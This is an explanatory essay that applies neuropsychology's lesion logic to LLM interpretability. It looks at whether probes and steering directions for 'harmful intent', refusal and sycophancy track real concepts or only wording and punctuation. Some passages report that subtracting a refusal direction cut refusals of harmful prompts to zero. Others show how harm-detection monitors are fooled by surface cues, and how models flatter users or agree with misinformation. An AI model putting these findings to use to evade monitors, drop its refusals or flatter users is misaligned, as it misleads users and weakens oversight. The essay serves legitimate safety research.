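In a commentary on the article, Capitani and Laiacona answered that their studies already met the standard, because they had tested 60 healthy elderly people. Laws replied that these people averaged about 92% on living things and 96% on nonliving things, which was still too close to the ceiling. Other commentators objected that Laws had considered only picture naming. He answered that the questions they offered as better evidence had the same fault, because almost all the controls answered them correctly.

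Marshall and Gurd argued that extreme cases need no controls. If a patient draws a clock face with only the numbers from 12 to 6, nobody has to check whether healthy people do the same. Laws agreed, but pointed out that category deficits are usually differences of degree. Marshall and Gurd also feared that harder pictures would leave patients unable to name anything, but Laws's group had already found pictures of which Alzheimer's patients could name 25% and healthy people 75%.

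Bright and colleagues saw a contradiction between healthy people finding living things easier and so many patients losing their ability with them. Laws suggested that the brain might have a dedicated system for living things, which would help healthy people but could also be damaged selectively. He also suspected that easy tests had inflated the number of such patients.

Laws did not deny that category deficits exist. He cited a reanalysis by Rosazza and colleagues that used the approach he advocated and found a deficit for living things in one patient. He claimed that nobody had soundly demonstrated a *double* dissociation between living and nonliving things. His critics did not produce one that met his criteria, but those criteria are strict enough to exclude patients whose deficits may well be real.

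### An exaggerated version of normal performance

Difficulty explains most of the pattern in Alzheimer's disease. In *The naming profile in Alzheimer patients parallels that of elderly controls*, Gale, Irvine and colleagues (2008) showed 100 pictures to 28 patients and 24 healthy elderly people. The patients named 81% of the nonliving things and 72% of the living things, while the controls named 96% and 95%.

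The researchers then tried to predict how many patients would name each picture. They started with four "nuisance variables": familiarity, word frequency, visual complexity and the age at which people learn the word. These explained 39% of the variance. Adding category (living or nonliving) explained another 10%, and then adding the share of controls who named the picture explained a further 29%. When the researchers added that share before category, it explained 36% and category only 3%.

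The abstract says that the nuisance variables and category "uniquely" accounted for 39% and 3%, but the two figures are not comparable. The 39% includes everything the nuisance variables shared with the other predictors, because they were entered first, while the 3% includes only what nothing else could explain, because category was entered last. Category's contribution was 10% or 3%, depending on the order.

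Patients and controls also had trouble with the same subcategories, most with vegetables and musical instruments and least with body parts and clothing. Even when the controls as a group scored close to ceiling, their few errors helped predict which pictures the patients would fail on. For these patients, "harder items" is a better label than "living things". That label may not fit JBR, who had a different kind of brain damage.

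### Ablation as a lesion, steering as stimulation

Ablation and *steering*, which adds a feature's direction to the activity, correspond to damaging and stimulating a brain. For activity *x* and a direction *u* of length 1:

$$x_{\text{ablated}} = x - (u \cdot x)\,u, \qquad x_{\text{steered}} = x + c\,u$$

The number *c* sets the steering strength. If ablation changes a behaviour, the behaviour depended on activity along *u*, at least under the conditions of the test. If steering changes it, more activity along *u* is enough to change it. Neither result shows what activity along *u* normally represents.

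Suppose that ablating a "harmful intent" feature reduces refusals but does not affect arithmetic. This is a single dissociation, and refusal may just be easier to disrupt than arithmetic. Researchers can check by ablating random directions of similar strength. If these also reduce refusals before they affect arithmetic, the effect is not specific to the feature. Finding another feature whose removal impairs arithmetic but not refusal would complete a double dissociation, but it would not show whether the first feature represents harmful intent or violent wording. Testing that requires a double dissociation between recognising intent and recognising violent wording, using prompts in which the two vary independently.

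A failed ablation is also hard to interpret. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied how the small model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Some SAE features responded strongly when a particular name was the right answer. Ablating one such feature reduced the model's preference for the right name by 0.7 on the log-odds scale, which roughly halves the odds. Yet with fifteen of these features ablated at once, the model still chose correctly on 98% of prompts.

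Accuracy also has a ceiling effect here. The unaltered model favoured the right name by an average of 3.73, or about 42 to 1, so it could lose much of that preference without making a mistake. The fifteen features explained only 31% of the variation in the model's activity, so other activity may also have carried the name. The features that responded most selectively to a name tended to have less effect on the answer (a correlation of −0.56), so a clean set of top examples is a poor guide to a feature's causal importance.

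A third possibility is that the researcher removed the wrong kind of part. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained small networks on several tasks, including responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. In one type of network, ablating the units most specialised for each task produced no double dissociation (a score of 0.00). Ablating groups of directions that served each task gave a score of 0.37, or 0.47 when the directions did not have to be at right angles, so the network had separable functions that ablating the specialised units had not revealed.

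They also report separate groups of directions for grammar and meaning in language models. They tested these by checking which sentences lay closest together along each group of directions, rather than by ablation. They acknowledge that the paraphrases they used as examples of shared meaning often shared many words too, so the directions labelled "meaning" may partly reflect vocabulary.

### Reading a property without driving behaviour

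A feature can track a property accurately without affecting what the model does about it. Suppose a behaviour depends on the dot product *r* · *x*, where *x* is the model's activation and *r* is the direction later layers respond to. Steering with strength *c* along the feature's direction *u* changes this product by *c*(*r* · *u*). If *u* is at right angles to *r*, steering has no effect on the behaviour, however well the feature detects its concept.

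In a 2026 experiment, the model Gemma 4 E4B was trained on conversations that began with five numbers, one for each of five personality traits, followed by replies written to match. A neuroticism value of 0.90, for example, went with anxious replies. Some SAE units tracked the neuroticism number closely, with correlations of up to about 0.9, but steering with them had little or no reliable effect.

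The experimenter then calculated the difference in means between anxious, unstable prompts and calm ones. Adding this direction reliably made the model's replies more neurotic. Of the 32 SAE units that contributed most to the direction, eleven distinguished anxious from calm language and none were number-reading units. The number-reading units evidently responded to a digit in the prompt, so "neuroticism" would have been the wrong label for them.

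In 90 replies that the model generated with different settings, the neuroticism number was almost unrelated to how neurotic the replies were (correlation −0.015). The training had apparently failed to make the number control the trait, so it is less surprising that units that tracked the number did not control the trait either. The result still shows that a unit can track a written instruction that has little effect on behaviour.

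The units used for detection and steering sometimes overlap. For refusal, 13 of the 32 main units in the steering direction were also among the top detectors. Subtracting the direction reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 100% to 0%, and adding it raised refusals of harmless prompts from 0% to 90%. Each behaviour therefore needs its own test of whether a good detector also works for steering, and some features labelled "deception" have failed that test.

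### Steering through a correlate

Successful steering can also support the wrong label. If harmful intent and violent wording always occur together in the researcher's examples, the difference in means combines the effect of intent on the activity, **α**, with that of wording, **β**. Steering then changes the later response by

$$c\,(r \cdot \alpha + r \cdot \beta)$$

If the model refuses because of violent wording alone, *r* · **α** is zero, but steering still increases refusals because it also adds **β**. The researcher then wrongly concludes that the model refuses because of intent. Stronger steering will not reveal the error, since it increases both parts equally. A crossed design will, because when all four combinations of intent and wording are equally common, the wording averages out and the difference in means points along **α** alone. Steering along **α** then has no effect on refusals,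 which shows that they do not depend on intent. For the same reason, selective steering, which researchers have attempted with sycophancy, is better evidence for a label than a large effect on one behaviour.

Ablating one feature may leave other traces of the concept in the activity, as may have happened with Munigety's fifteen features. *Concept erasure* instead changes the activity until a linear probe, trained in the usual way, can do no better than give every example the same score. A simple method is to remove the direction along which the average activity differs between examples with and without the concept. If a behaviour survives erasure, it did not depend on any linear trace of the concept at that layer, although later layers might still use information that a linear probe cannot read.

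Erasure has the same weakness as steering when the concept and its correlate always occur together. In this invented example, intent shifts the first number by 1, wording shifts the second by 2, and the researcher erases the direction (1, 2), having seen only prompts like those in the first two rows:

| Prompt | Activity before | Activity after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, violent wording | (1, 2) | (0, 0) |
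| Harmless, mild wording | (−1, −2) | (0, 0) |
| Harmful, mild wording | (1, −2) | (1.6, −0.8) |
| Harmless, violent wording | (−1, 2) | (−1.6, 0.8) |

The erasure looks complete on the researcher's own data, but on the other two kinds of prompt a probe can still separate harmful from harmless perfectly. With all four kinds in the data, the researcher would have found the direction (1, 0) for intent and (0, 1) for wording, and could have erased each separately. If the model still refused harmful prompts after the wording direction was erased, but stopped refusing them after the intent direction was erased, the label "harmful intent" would have much better support.

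### Where the comparison with patients breaks down

In most respects, models are much easier to study than patients. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) describes the absence of a component in a model as exact, verifiable and reproducible. An infection or a stroke damages whatever it reaches, and no two patients have the same damage. A researcher can remove one direction from a model, restore it a second later and repeat the test on thousands of new prompts. They can also observe the model's activity directly, whereas neuropsychologists had to infer from a patient's wrong answers what the patient had lost.

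Using models also avoids much of the problem that Laws described. Neuropsychologists almost never have a patient's scores from before the illness, so they have to use other people as controls. Researchers can compare an ablated model with the same model without the ablation, which is a perfectly matched control. Ceiling effects can still occur, but researchers can avoid them by measuring the probability of each answer as well as whether it was right.

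That 2026 paper also proposes comparing patients with models that never had a given component. For questions about the sounds of words, for example, this could be a model trained only on text. Such a model has had all of its training to find other ways of doing the task, so it may resemble a person born without an ability more than one who lost it in adulthood.

Compensation can complicate ablation too. Patients often improve quickly after brain damage and may have relearned part of what they lost by the time researchers test them. An ablated model doesn't relearn, since its connections stay fixed during the test, but its later layers receive altered activity and may contribute more than usual in response. A small effect could mean either that the feature did little or that other components compensated for its absence. Munigety's result does not distinguish these explanations. Researchers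 could measure whether other components in the model change their contribution when the feature is absent, which would be very difficult in a patient.

Interventions can also put a model into states that never occur in ordinary use. If the activity along a direction normally lies between 0 and 5, adding 50 gives later layers an input unlike anything in training. The model may then produce strange or repetitive text, which a judge looking for neuroticism or deceit may well interpret as showing it. Even setting a feature to zero can be abnormal if the feature is always somewhat active, so researchers sometimes set it to its average instead. Steering is more convincing when the effect appears within the direction's normal range of activity, grows steadily with steering strength and does not appear with random directions of the same size.

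## Do "harmful intent" detectors respond to intent or to wording?

Ablation and steering cannot show whether a "harmful intent" detector responds to intent or to wording without prompts in which the two conflict. Wang and colleagues built several sets of such prompts in 2025, after noticing that probes did badly on unfamiliar data.

The researchers used seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They trained each probe on the activity at the last token of a prompt to separate one collection of harmful prompts from one collection of harmless ones. On new prompts from the same two collections, accuracy was always above 98%. For a harder test, they trained the probes on Alpaca, a collection of harmless instructions, and one of two harmful collections. They then tested them on three collections not used in training: HarmBench and AdvBench, which are harmful, and Dolly, which is harmless.

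| Harmful prompts in training | Detected in HarmBench | Detected in AdvBench | Dolly prompts correctly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 11–31% | 12–43% | 79–88% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 0–8% | 0–15% | 89–95% |

The probes in the bottom row labelled nearly every unfamiliar prompt harmless, so they caught fewer of the harmful prompts than the half that random guessing would catch. A likely reason is the form of the prompts. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while HarmBench and AdvBench, like Alpaca, consist mostly of instructions. A probe that had learned to label questions harmful and instructions harmless would produce roughly these numbers.

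The percentages also depend on the probe's cut-off. If all the scores in a new collection shift downwards, a probe can miss every harmful prompt and still rank them all above the harmless ones. That ranking would show up in AUROC but not in accuracy.

The next comparison was with naive Bayes classifiers, which add up evidence from single words and short word sequences without using a language model. These classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate on the original collections, mostly above 95%. Wording alone was therefore nearly enough for this task, so the probes' high scores are no evidence that they detected anything more, though this does not prove that they relied on wording.

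### Harmless prompts in the form of harmful ones

The most direct test used "cleaned" prompts. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent and kept the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The cleaned prompts are harmless, and the right answer for all of them is "harmless". A probe on Gemma-3-4b that had learned from AdvBench and Alpaca was right on 24.4% of the cleaned AdvBench prompts, which means that it flagged about three quarters of them as harmful. (One caption in the paper credits the probes with "high accuracy on cleaned malicious content", but that is true only if flagging a bread recipe counts as correct.)

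GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned prompts, keeping their innocent meaning but changing their phrasing. The Gemma probe's accuracy rose to 82.7%. The other two models showed the same pattern:

| Model | Cleaned AdvBench prompts flagged | Flagged after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 76% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74% | 0.2% |

Form must account for most of the false alarms, since form changed between the two columns while meaning stayed the same. Alarming words cannot explain them, because the cleaning had removed those words. But these probes also respond to alarming words, as shown by their false alarms on prompts like the one about killing a Python process.

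Part of the "form" may have been the full stop at the end of a prompt. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that every AdvBench prompt ended with a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did, so punctuation alone separated the two collections with an AUROC above 0.99. If Wang and colleagues used the prompts unchanged, their probes had this easy cue. The full stop cannot be the whole explanation, because the HarmBench prompts had no final punctuation and the Gemma probe for that collection also flagged about three quarters of the cleaned versions.

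### Is the method at fault, or the data?

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is "inherent to the probing paradigm". They found the same failure in early, middle and late layers, with three kinds of classifier, and in models with and without the training that turns them into assistants. However, all of these probes learned from similar data, in which the harmful prompts came from one source and the harmless ones from another. The data could also explain why changing the layer or the classifier made little difference.

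Their experiments are convincing evidence against these probes, but they leave open whether the models, which did so well on direct questions, represent harm. Their other evidence about the models is a set of plots in which harmful prompts and their cleaned versions fall close together. These plots show only the directions in which activity varies most, and intent may lie along one with less variation. Llorente-Saguer found his harm direction at about 82° to the direction in which activity on harmless prompts varied most, so a plot of this kind would be a poor place to look for it.

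His results are the best evidence against Wang and colleagues' conclusion. He stripped the final punctuation from every prompt and fitted a harm direction in each of 12 small models, using 100 prompts from AdvBench and 100 from Alpaca. He took each activation's highest value across all the tokens in the prompt, rather than its value at the last token. Averaged over the models, the AUROC was at least 0.96 for every pairing of a harmful collection with a harmless one. These pairings included harmful collections not used to fit the direction, and XSTest, the set of harmless prompts with alarming words.

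The direction separated harmful prompts from XSTest slightly better than from ordinary Alpaca prompts (0.979 against 0.961 for HarmBench). If it responded even partly to alarming words, XSTest prompts should have been harder to separate from them. The direction may ignore those words, but the form of the prompts may also have helped, because XSTest consists mostly of short questions and the harmful collections mostly of instructions.

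The two studies can both be right, because they differ in the prompts, the punctuation, the tokens they read and the measure they use. No experiment has varied these one at a time. A high AUROC can also overstate how useful a detector would be as a monitor. Llorente-Saguer's direction had an AUROC of 0.98, but with the cut-off set so that 1% of harmless prompts raised an alarm, it caught 80% of the harmful ones on average. ShieldGemma, a separate safety classifier, had an AUROC of 0.94 on the same prompts and caught only 30% at the same false-alarm rate.

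### A score of 0.9 from an untrained model

Maruyama and Pace showed in an exploratory study how little a high AUROC can mean. They took 39 snapshots of the model Olmo 3 7B over the course of its training, starting with its random initial weights. At each snapshot, they computed a difference in means between harmful BeaverTails prompts and harmless Alpaca prompts for seven kinds of harm. The AUROC was already about 0.9 with the random weights, although they had expected it to rise as the model learned.

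A randomly initialized model has not learned anything about harm, but it still assigns each word its own vector, so a direction in its activations can act as a crude word count. When a language model rewrote the test prompts in different words with the same meaning, the AUROC at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, and it improved gradually with training.

They also tried Wang and colleagues' prompts. On harmful prompts and their cleaned versions, the untrained model scored roughly 0.5 to 0.7, and later snapshots did better. When they replaced the cleaned prompts with the reworded ones, early snapshots scored high again. The rewording had given the harmless prompts a distinct style, which the direction could use to separate them from the harmful ones. The rewording may therefore have improved Wang and colleagues' probes because of this difference in style.

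The rise on the cleaned set is good evidence that training taught the model something relevant, but it is less clear whether that was intent. A harmful prompt and its cleaned version have the same form but differ in exactly the words that name the harm. A model that has learned that "bomb" and "grenade" are related could separate the two prompts without recognizing what the user wants. XSTest has the opposite gap, since it matches the alarming words but not the form.

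### When the ranking turns upside down

A 2026 workshop paper, *The Illusion of Intent*, describes probes as "sophisticated keyword counters". Removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC of probes on several models from 1.0 to below 0.10.

The probe ranked the two groups in reverse order rather than at random. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.90, so the activity still distinguished the groups.

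A word counter could produce an AUC of 0.10 if the harmful prompts had lost their alarming words and the harmless prompts had kept theirs. Suppose no harmful prompt contains an alarming word and 80% of the harmless prompts contain at least one. A harmful prompt then never has a higher count than a harmless one, and it ties with the 20% that contain none. Each tie counts as half, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Since 80% is a lot, the editing probably also changed something else, such as how natural the prompts sounded.

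Deleting words can also change whether a prompt is harmful. Without the word "bomb", a request for instructions may be harmless, and a low score would then be correct. The paper's other test avoids this problem by comparing harmful and harmless prompts that share their vocabulary but differ in intent. Standard probes had weaknesses on that test too.

### Training on matched pairs

The same kind of pair can be used for training. Suppose that intent shifts the activity by **α** in a harmful prompt and by −**α** in a harmless one, and let **w** stand for the effect of everything else in the prompt. The difference in means is then

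$$2\alpha + (\bar{w}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{w}_{\text{harmless}})$$

If the two sets come from different sources, the bracket contains their differences in vocabulary, length, form and punctuation, and it may well be larger than 2**α**. If every harmful prompt has a harmless partner that matches it in all these respects, the bracket is close to zero. It cannot be exactly zero, because two prompts with different intents must differ somewhere in the text. For example, "my account" and "my neighbour's account" differ in who owns the account, and a probe trained only on such pairs might learn to detect mentions of neighbours instead of harmful intent.

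*The Illusion of Intent* proposes Contrastive Intent Probing, which trains a probe on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts instead of on separate sets of each. In a small pilot, it did substantially better than standard probes at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones with the same vocabulary. This is encouraging, but those prompts are also the most like its training data, so prompts from new datasets would be a harder test.

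In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (November 2026), Wu and Shi described 70 everyday events in four versions each, identical except for one sentence that gave the person's motive as duty, concern for others, self-interest or a wish to harm someone. They trained a probe for each motive on Gemma 4 12B and scaled its readings so that 1 was the average for texts that stated the motive and 0 was the average for texts that stated its opposite.

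They then gave the model a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. When the doctor reported the colleague, the model rated the doctor's wish to harm him lower than people did. The model might have detected malice but left it out of its ratings, or it might not have detected any. The probe's readings were also low (0.10 when the doctor reported the colleague within the clinic and 0.16 when he went to the authorities) and did not differ significantly from the model's ratings on the same scale.

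The researchers ran *positive controls*, tests in which malice was certainly present, because a low reading would mean nothing if the probe could not detect malice. When the story stated outright that the doctor wanted to harm his colleague, the probe's reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. When they added only a reason for resentment, the reading rose by 0.24 and the model's rating by 0.20. The probe could therefore detect a motive that the text only implied.

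The probe for self-interest did less well. A sentence about the two doctors competing for the same job raised the model's rating of self-interest by 0.50, but the probe's reading by only 0.03 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.32). Even when the story stated the motive, the reading reached only 0.57 to 0.68. Wu and Shi also report little self-interest inside the model, but that finding is weaker than the one about malice because their own control shows that the probe can miss self-interest.

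Steering also cast doubt on how specific these directions are. Adding the direction for one of the two selfish or hostile motives brought the ratings of both to the human level, so that direction might represent something broader, such as a bad opinion of the doctor.

These probes detect the motives of a character in a story. People who ask a chatbot for something dangerous rarely say why they want it, so the relevant controls for a monitor are the ones where the motive is implied.

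### Asking for more than one suspicious word

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, changed the probe's training objective and kept the training data the same. They studied monitors for chemical and biological weapons, where a biologist's ordinary questions contain the same terms as a dangerous request. Earlier probes raised false alarms even though they had been trained on many harmless scientific conversations. The researchers attributed this to how these probes combine their scores, which lets a few high-scoring tokens decide the result for a whole conversation.

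Their probe scores every token, averages the scores over each stretch of 16 tokens, and takes the mean of the eight highest averages. In the formula as written, the stretches overlap, so the eight highest averages can all come from one part of the conversation rather than several. For example, a single token with a score of 32 among zeros raises the average of 16 neighbouring stretches to 2. The mean of the eight highest is then 2, the same as the highest alone, so taking the mean gives no extra protection against one isolated word.

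A second change addresses that problem more directly. Training penalizes the probe when the averages vary widely within a harmless conversation, which discourages sudden peaks. The researchers do not apply the penalty to harmful conversations, because real evidence of harm may appear in separate places.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the new probe's detection rate was about 36% higher, in relative terms, than that of strong earlier probes. It also closed 31% of the gap between an AUROC of 0.974 and a perfect score. On more general conversations about high-stakes situations, it improved on the closest earlier method by about one percentage point or less, and some other probes did slightly better. The method seems to help most where conversations are long and experts have defined what counts as harmful.

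### Do SAE features resist misleading cues better?

An ordinary probe can use all of a model's activations, so it can pick up any accidental difference between two sets of examples. A probe limited to a few SAE units has less opportunity to do this. If some SAE units represent danger or violence, the probe should select those and ignore the accidental differences. In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this expectation on harmful intent, hoping the SAE probe would do better.

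The probes were trained on Gemma 2 9B's activations for prompts from HarmBench and Alpaca, then tested on other datasets. Some harmful prompts had jailbreak text added and others had a harmless task added, so that intent varied separately from wording. For example, a dangerous request becomes harmless if the user only wants to know how many words it contains. The test set used different jailbreaks and harmless tasks from the training set, so memorising the additions would not help. A probe could still have learned that tasks about editing or counting text are harmless, which is a correlate, though a fairly sensible one.

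The ordinary probe stayed nearly perfect on new data, and no single SAE unit matched it there. Probes that combined at least five units were nearly perfect on familiar data but lost more accuracy than the ordinary probe on new data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) held out whole collections of malicious prompts and found a similar gap. Probes on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.912, against 0.838 for probes on SAE features. The paper also cites an earlier comparison on 113 tasks in which SAE probes did worse in 98% of settings.

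The SAE did help the DeepMind team find a flaw in its data. One of the units that best separated the team's two collections responded to question marks, and it separated them because only Alpaca, not HarmBench, contained questions. The team corrected the data before the final comparison, which also helped the ordinary probe. Without the SAE's labels, that probe might have learned to detect question marks, and the result might have been closer.

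A reader of the post questioned what the contest measured, since a probe learns whatever concept the benchmark's labellers had in mind. The model may have a slightly different concept, which the reader called "schmarmful intent", and the SAE may have found that one. The SAE feature would then lose on the benchmark even though it described the model better. The reader compared this to a general commanding foreign troops, who has to understand their slightly different idea of honour to predict what they will do.

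This is a fair point about explanation, but a company that wants to catch dangerous requests needs the benchmark's concept or a better one of its own. The point also only partly fits the results. If the SAE had found a different concept, we would expect mistakes on familiar data too, but with five or more units there were hardly any. Accuracy fell only on new data, which looks more like reliance on a correlate.

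Marks, whose team had proposed SHIFT, raised a different objection. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better, so the experiment tested a theory about classifiers more than it tested SAEs. He thought it would be fairer to let people read the labels and exclude units that looked irrelevant. A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that such a large gap implied the SAE had not found the right concepts. Smith and colleagues themselves wrote that, in hindsight, they were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat an ordinary probe.

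The reader suggested separating the model's concept of harmful intent from the benchmark's by testing whether a feature predicts the model's behaviour, such as refusals. But a feature could predict refusals well because it tracks refusal itself rather than harmful intent.

### Harmful, or about to refuse?

Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), tried to separate harmfulness from refusal. Chatbot software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark the end of the turn, and the model processes these before it replies. To do this, the researchers compared the model's activity at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the added tokens.

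They sorted prompts into four groups, which together make a crossed design:

| | Model refuses | Model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction | usual case | mistake |
| Harmless instruction | mistake | usual case |

Zhao and colleagues compared the model's activity on its mistakes with two clusters, harmful prompts it had refused and harmless prompts it had accepted. At the end of the instruction, harmful prompts that the model had accepted lay closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless prompts that it had refused lay closer to the harmless one. At the end of the tokens added after the instruction, each kind of mistake lay closer to the cluster that had received the same response. The activity therefore seemed to reflect harmfulness at the first position and the coming reply at the second. The difference in means at each position gave a "harmfulness" direction and a "refusal" direction,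 and their cosine similarity in Llama 2 was only about 0.1.

Steering with either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless instructions, so refusals could not distinguish the two. The researchers therefore added a question to the prompt asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

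The change to "Certainly" is strong evidence for the first label, because a direction that only caused refusals should not make a model say that cakes are dangerous. The other result is harder to interpret because the model was already going to answer "No", which is also a typical word of refusal. In the team's example of a request about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The direction probably makes words such as "No" and "Sorry" more likely whatever the question, and is unlikely to have made the model judge bombs harmless.

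One reader of the team's summary similarly objected that answering "No" to a question differs from declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that "refusal" mainly described what the direction does, and that it may affect the words of the reply only shallowly. If so, "refusal wording" would be a more accurate label than "refusal".

Other work supports the separation between harm and refusal but shows that it depends on the layer. *HARC* found separate directions for the two in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B the directions were most alike around layer 12, so a feature from that depth could deserve either label. Llorente-Saguer tested versions of several models that no longer refused, and the AUROC of his harm direction for detecting harmful prompts changed by at most 0.003. That would be hard to explain if the direction tracked whether the model was about to refuse.

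He also found that there is no single harm direction. He read the same activity in two ways, as the maximum over the tokens and at the very end of the prompt, and the resulting directions were about 73° apart. Each still separated harmful from harmless prompts well when he applied it to the other reading. He leaves open whether they are two views of one feature or two separate features. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction can also differ between categories of risk, while the refusal direction varies less.

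The harmfulness direction comes from the last token of the instruction, so it may also track which token that is. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the identity of that token explained the readings along a similar direction in 71 of 75 training runs. If most harmful prompts end with a full stop and most harmless ones do not, a "harmfulness" direction at that position could largely detect punctuation. Zhao and colleagues' question about the cake makes this unlikely for their own models, since a full stop should not change the answer. Researchers could check for this problem more simply by ending every instruction with the same token.

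## Is a "sycophancy" feature distinct from agreement and praise?

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with a user, or excessive praise. It is harder to isolate than harmful intent because a sycophantic reply can have the same words as an honest one. "Yes, that's right" is accurate when the user's claim is true, but sycophantic when the claim is false and the model represents it as false. Flattery often includes both agreement and praise, so a feature that is active on "Great point, you're absolutely right" might represent sycophancy, agreement or praise.

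Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, built a crossed design to separate these. In one example the user says "I believe 18 − 12 = 5" and asks what the model believes. In other versions the user gives the right answer, 6. The model can agree or disagree with either claim:

| User's claim | Model agrees | Model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 18 − 12 = 6 | "6": genuine agreement | "5": incorrect disagreement |
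| 18 − 12 = 5 | "5": sycophantic agreement | "6": correct disagreement |

A model that can't subtract might answer 5 without deferring to the user. The researchers therefore kept only questions that the model could answer when asked neutrally. It had to give the right answer in at least 80% of 50 samples and assign that answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next most likely one.

They varied praise independently of the claim by adding remarks such as "You are brilliant" to some replies. They also varied the wording and included remarks that do not count as praise, such as "You are not exceptional" and "That's a passable question", so that a direction would not just track the vocabulary of praise. Some prompts introduced the user as a mathematics professor, which made praise for subtracting 12 from 18 unwarranted.

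The nine datasets covered arithmetic, cities and their countries, Spanish vocabulary, comparisons of numbers, and general claims, with negated versions of some. The five models came from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families and had between 4 and 70 billion parameters. For each behaviour, the researchers measured the model's activity at the end of each reply, then took the difference between the mean for replies that showed the behaviour and the mean for all other replies.

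### One direction in early layers, two in later ones

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They began to separate around layer 10, and by layer 25 their similarity was about 0.07. From layer 30 onwards, they became somewhat more similar again. The praise direction's cosine similarity to each of them stayed below 0.2 throughout the layers.

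The AUROC scores changed accordingly. On arithmetic, the directions for the two kinds of agreement scored roughly 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15 and above 0.97 in layers 20 to 30. The early scores need not reflect any detection of sycophancy, because a perfect detector of agreement would do as well. If all four cells of the grid are equally common, two thirds of the non-sycophantic replies are disagreements, which the detector would always rank below sycophantic ones. The other third are genuine agreements, which it would separate from sycophantic ones no better than chance, so its AUROC would be 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5, or about 0.83.

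The classifier's errors in Llama-3.3-70B confirm this. In layers 5 to 20, it confused agreement with disagreement in fewer than 1% of cases, but it recognised only 58% of sycophantic agreements as sycophantic and labelled nearly all the rest genuine. In layers 65 to 80, it recognised 93% of sycophantic agreements.

As with harm and refusal, a label can therefore be right at one layer and wrong at another, even when the researcher uses the same examples and method. A monitor that used the "sycophantic agreement" direction at layer 8 would flag any agreement by the model, whether or not it was sycophantic.

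### Steering one behaviour at a time

Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered three of the models to check whether the directions affected behaviour separately. The table gives the average change over all layers, in percentage points, and the largest change in either of the other two behaviours:

| Behaviour steered | Qwen3-30B: target | Qwen3-30B: largest side effect | Llama-3.1-8B: target | Llama-3.1-8B: largest side effect |
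|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Steering was still selective after the researchers removed the directions for the other two behaviours from the activity.

This is fairly good evidence in the case of praise, although the test was narrow. The model completed the words "you are ...", usually with one adjective, and a classifier judged whether the result was praise. A direction for positive adjectives might pass this test too.

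The evidence on the two kinds of agreement is weaker because of floor and ceiling effects. Half of the users' claims were true, and before steering, the model agreed with practically all of these and almost none of the false ones. The researchers therefore steered sycophantic agreement upwards and genuine agreement downwards. But both results would look selective even if the model had only a single setting for agreement. Turning it up would increase agreement only with false claims, because agreement with true ones was already near its maximum, and turning it down would reduce agreement only with true claims, because agreement with false ones was already near zero.

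A harder test avoids most of this problem. SycophancyEval includes questions that people often get wrong. In one, the user asks what lies beneath Denver airport and suggests a secret military base. Without steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its replies and with true claims in 6.2%. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered agreement with misinformation by 4.5 points and agreement with true claims by 0.2. Steering towards genuine agreement raised agreement with true claims by 2.9 points and agreement with misinformation by 0.9. These changes are small, but they are better evidence for two directions than the larger effects on arithmetic, because a single agreement direction should have moved both rates together.

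The other outside check, SYCON-Bench, uses multi-turn conversations in which the user presses a false assumption without stating it as a claim. New directions were derived from labelled SYCON-Bench replies. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give way 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for genuine agreement. The number of times the model changed its position hardly differed between the two, rising by 0.14 for sycophantic agreement and 0.10 for genuine agreement.

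The researchers list several limits. They studied three behaviours, although sycophancy also includes emotional validation and accepting a user's framing. They had no natural benchmark for praise. They used only linear methods on one part of the model's activity, so they may have missed other structure.

### Agreement plus a false answer

In this grid, every sycophantic agreement contains a false answer and every genuine agreement contains a true one. The "sycophantic agreement" direction might therefore combine two ordinary signals, one for agreement and one for falsehood. The model almost never agreed with false claims unprompted, so most of the sycophantic replies must have been supplied as input. The model could well have represented "18 − 12 = 5" as false, regardless of who said it or why.

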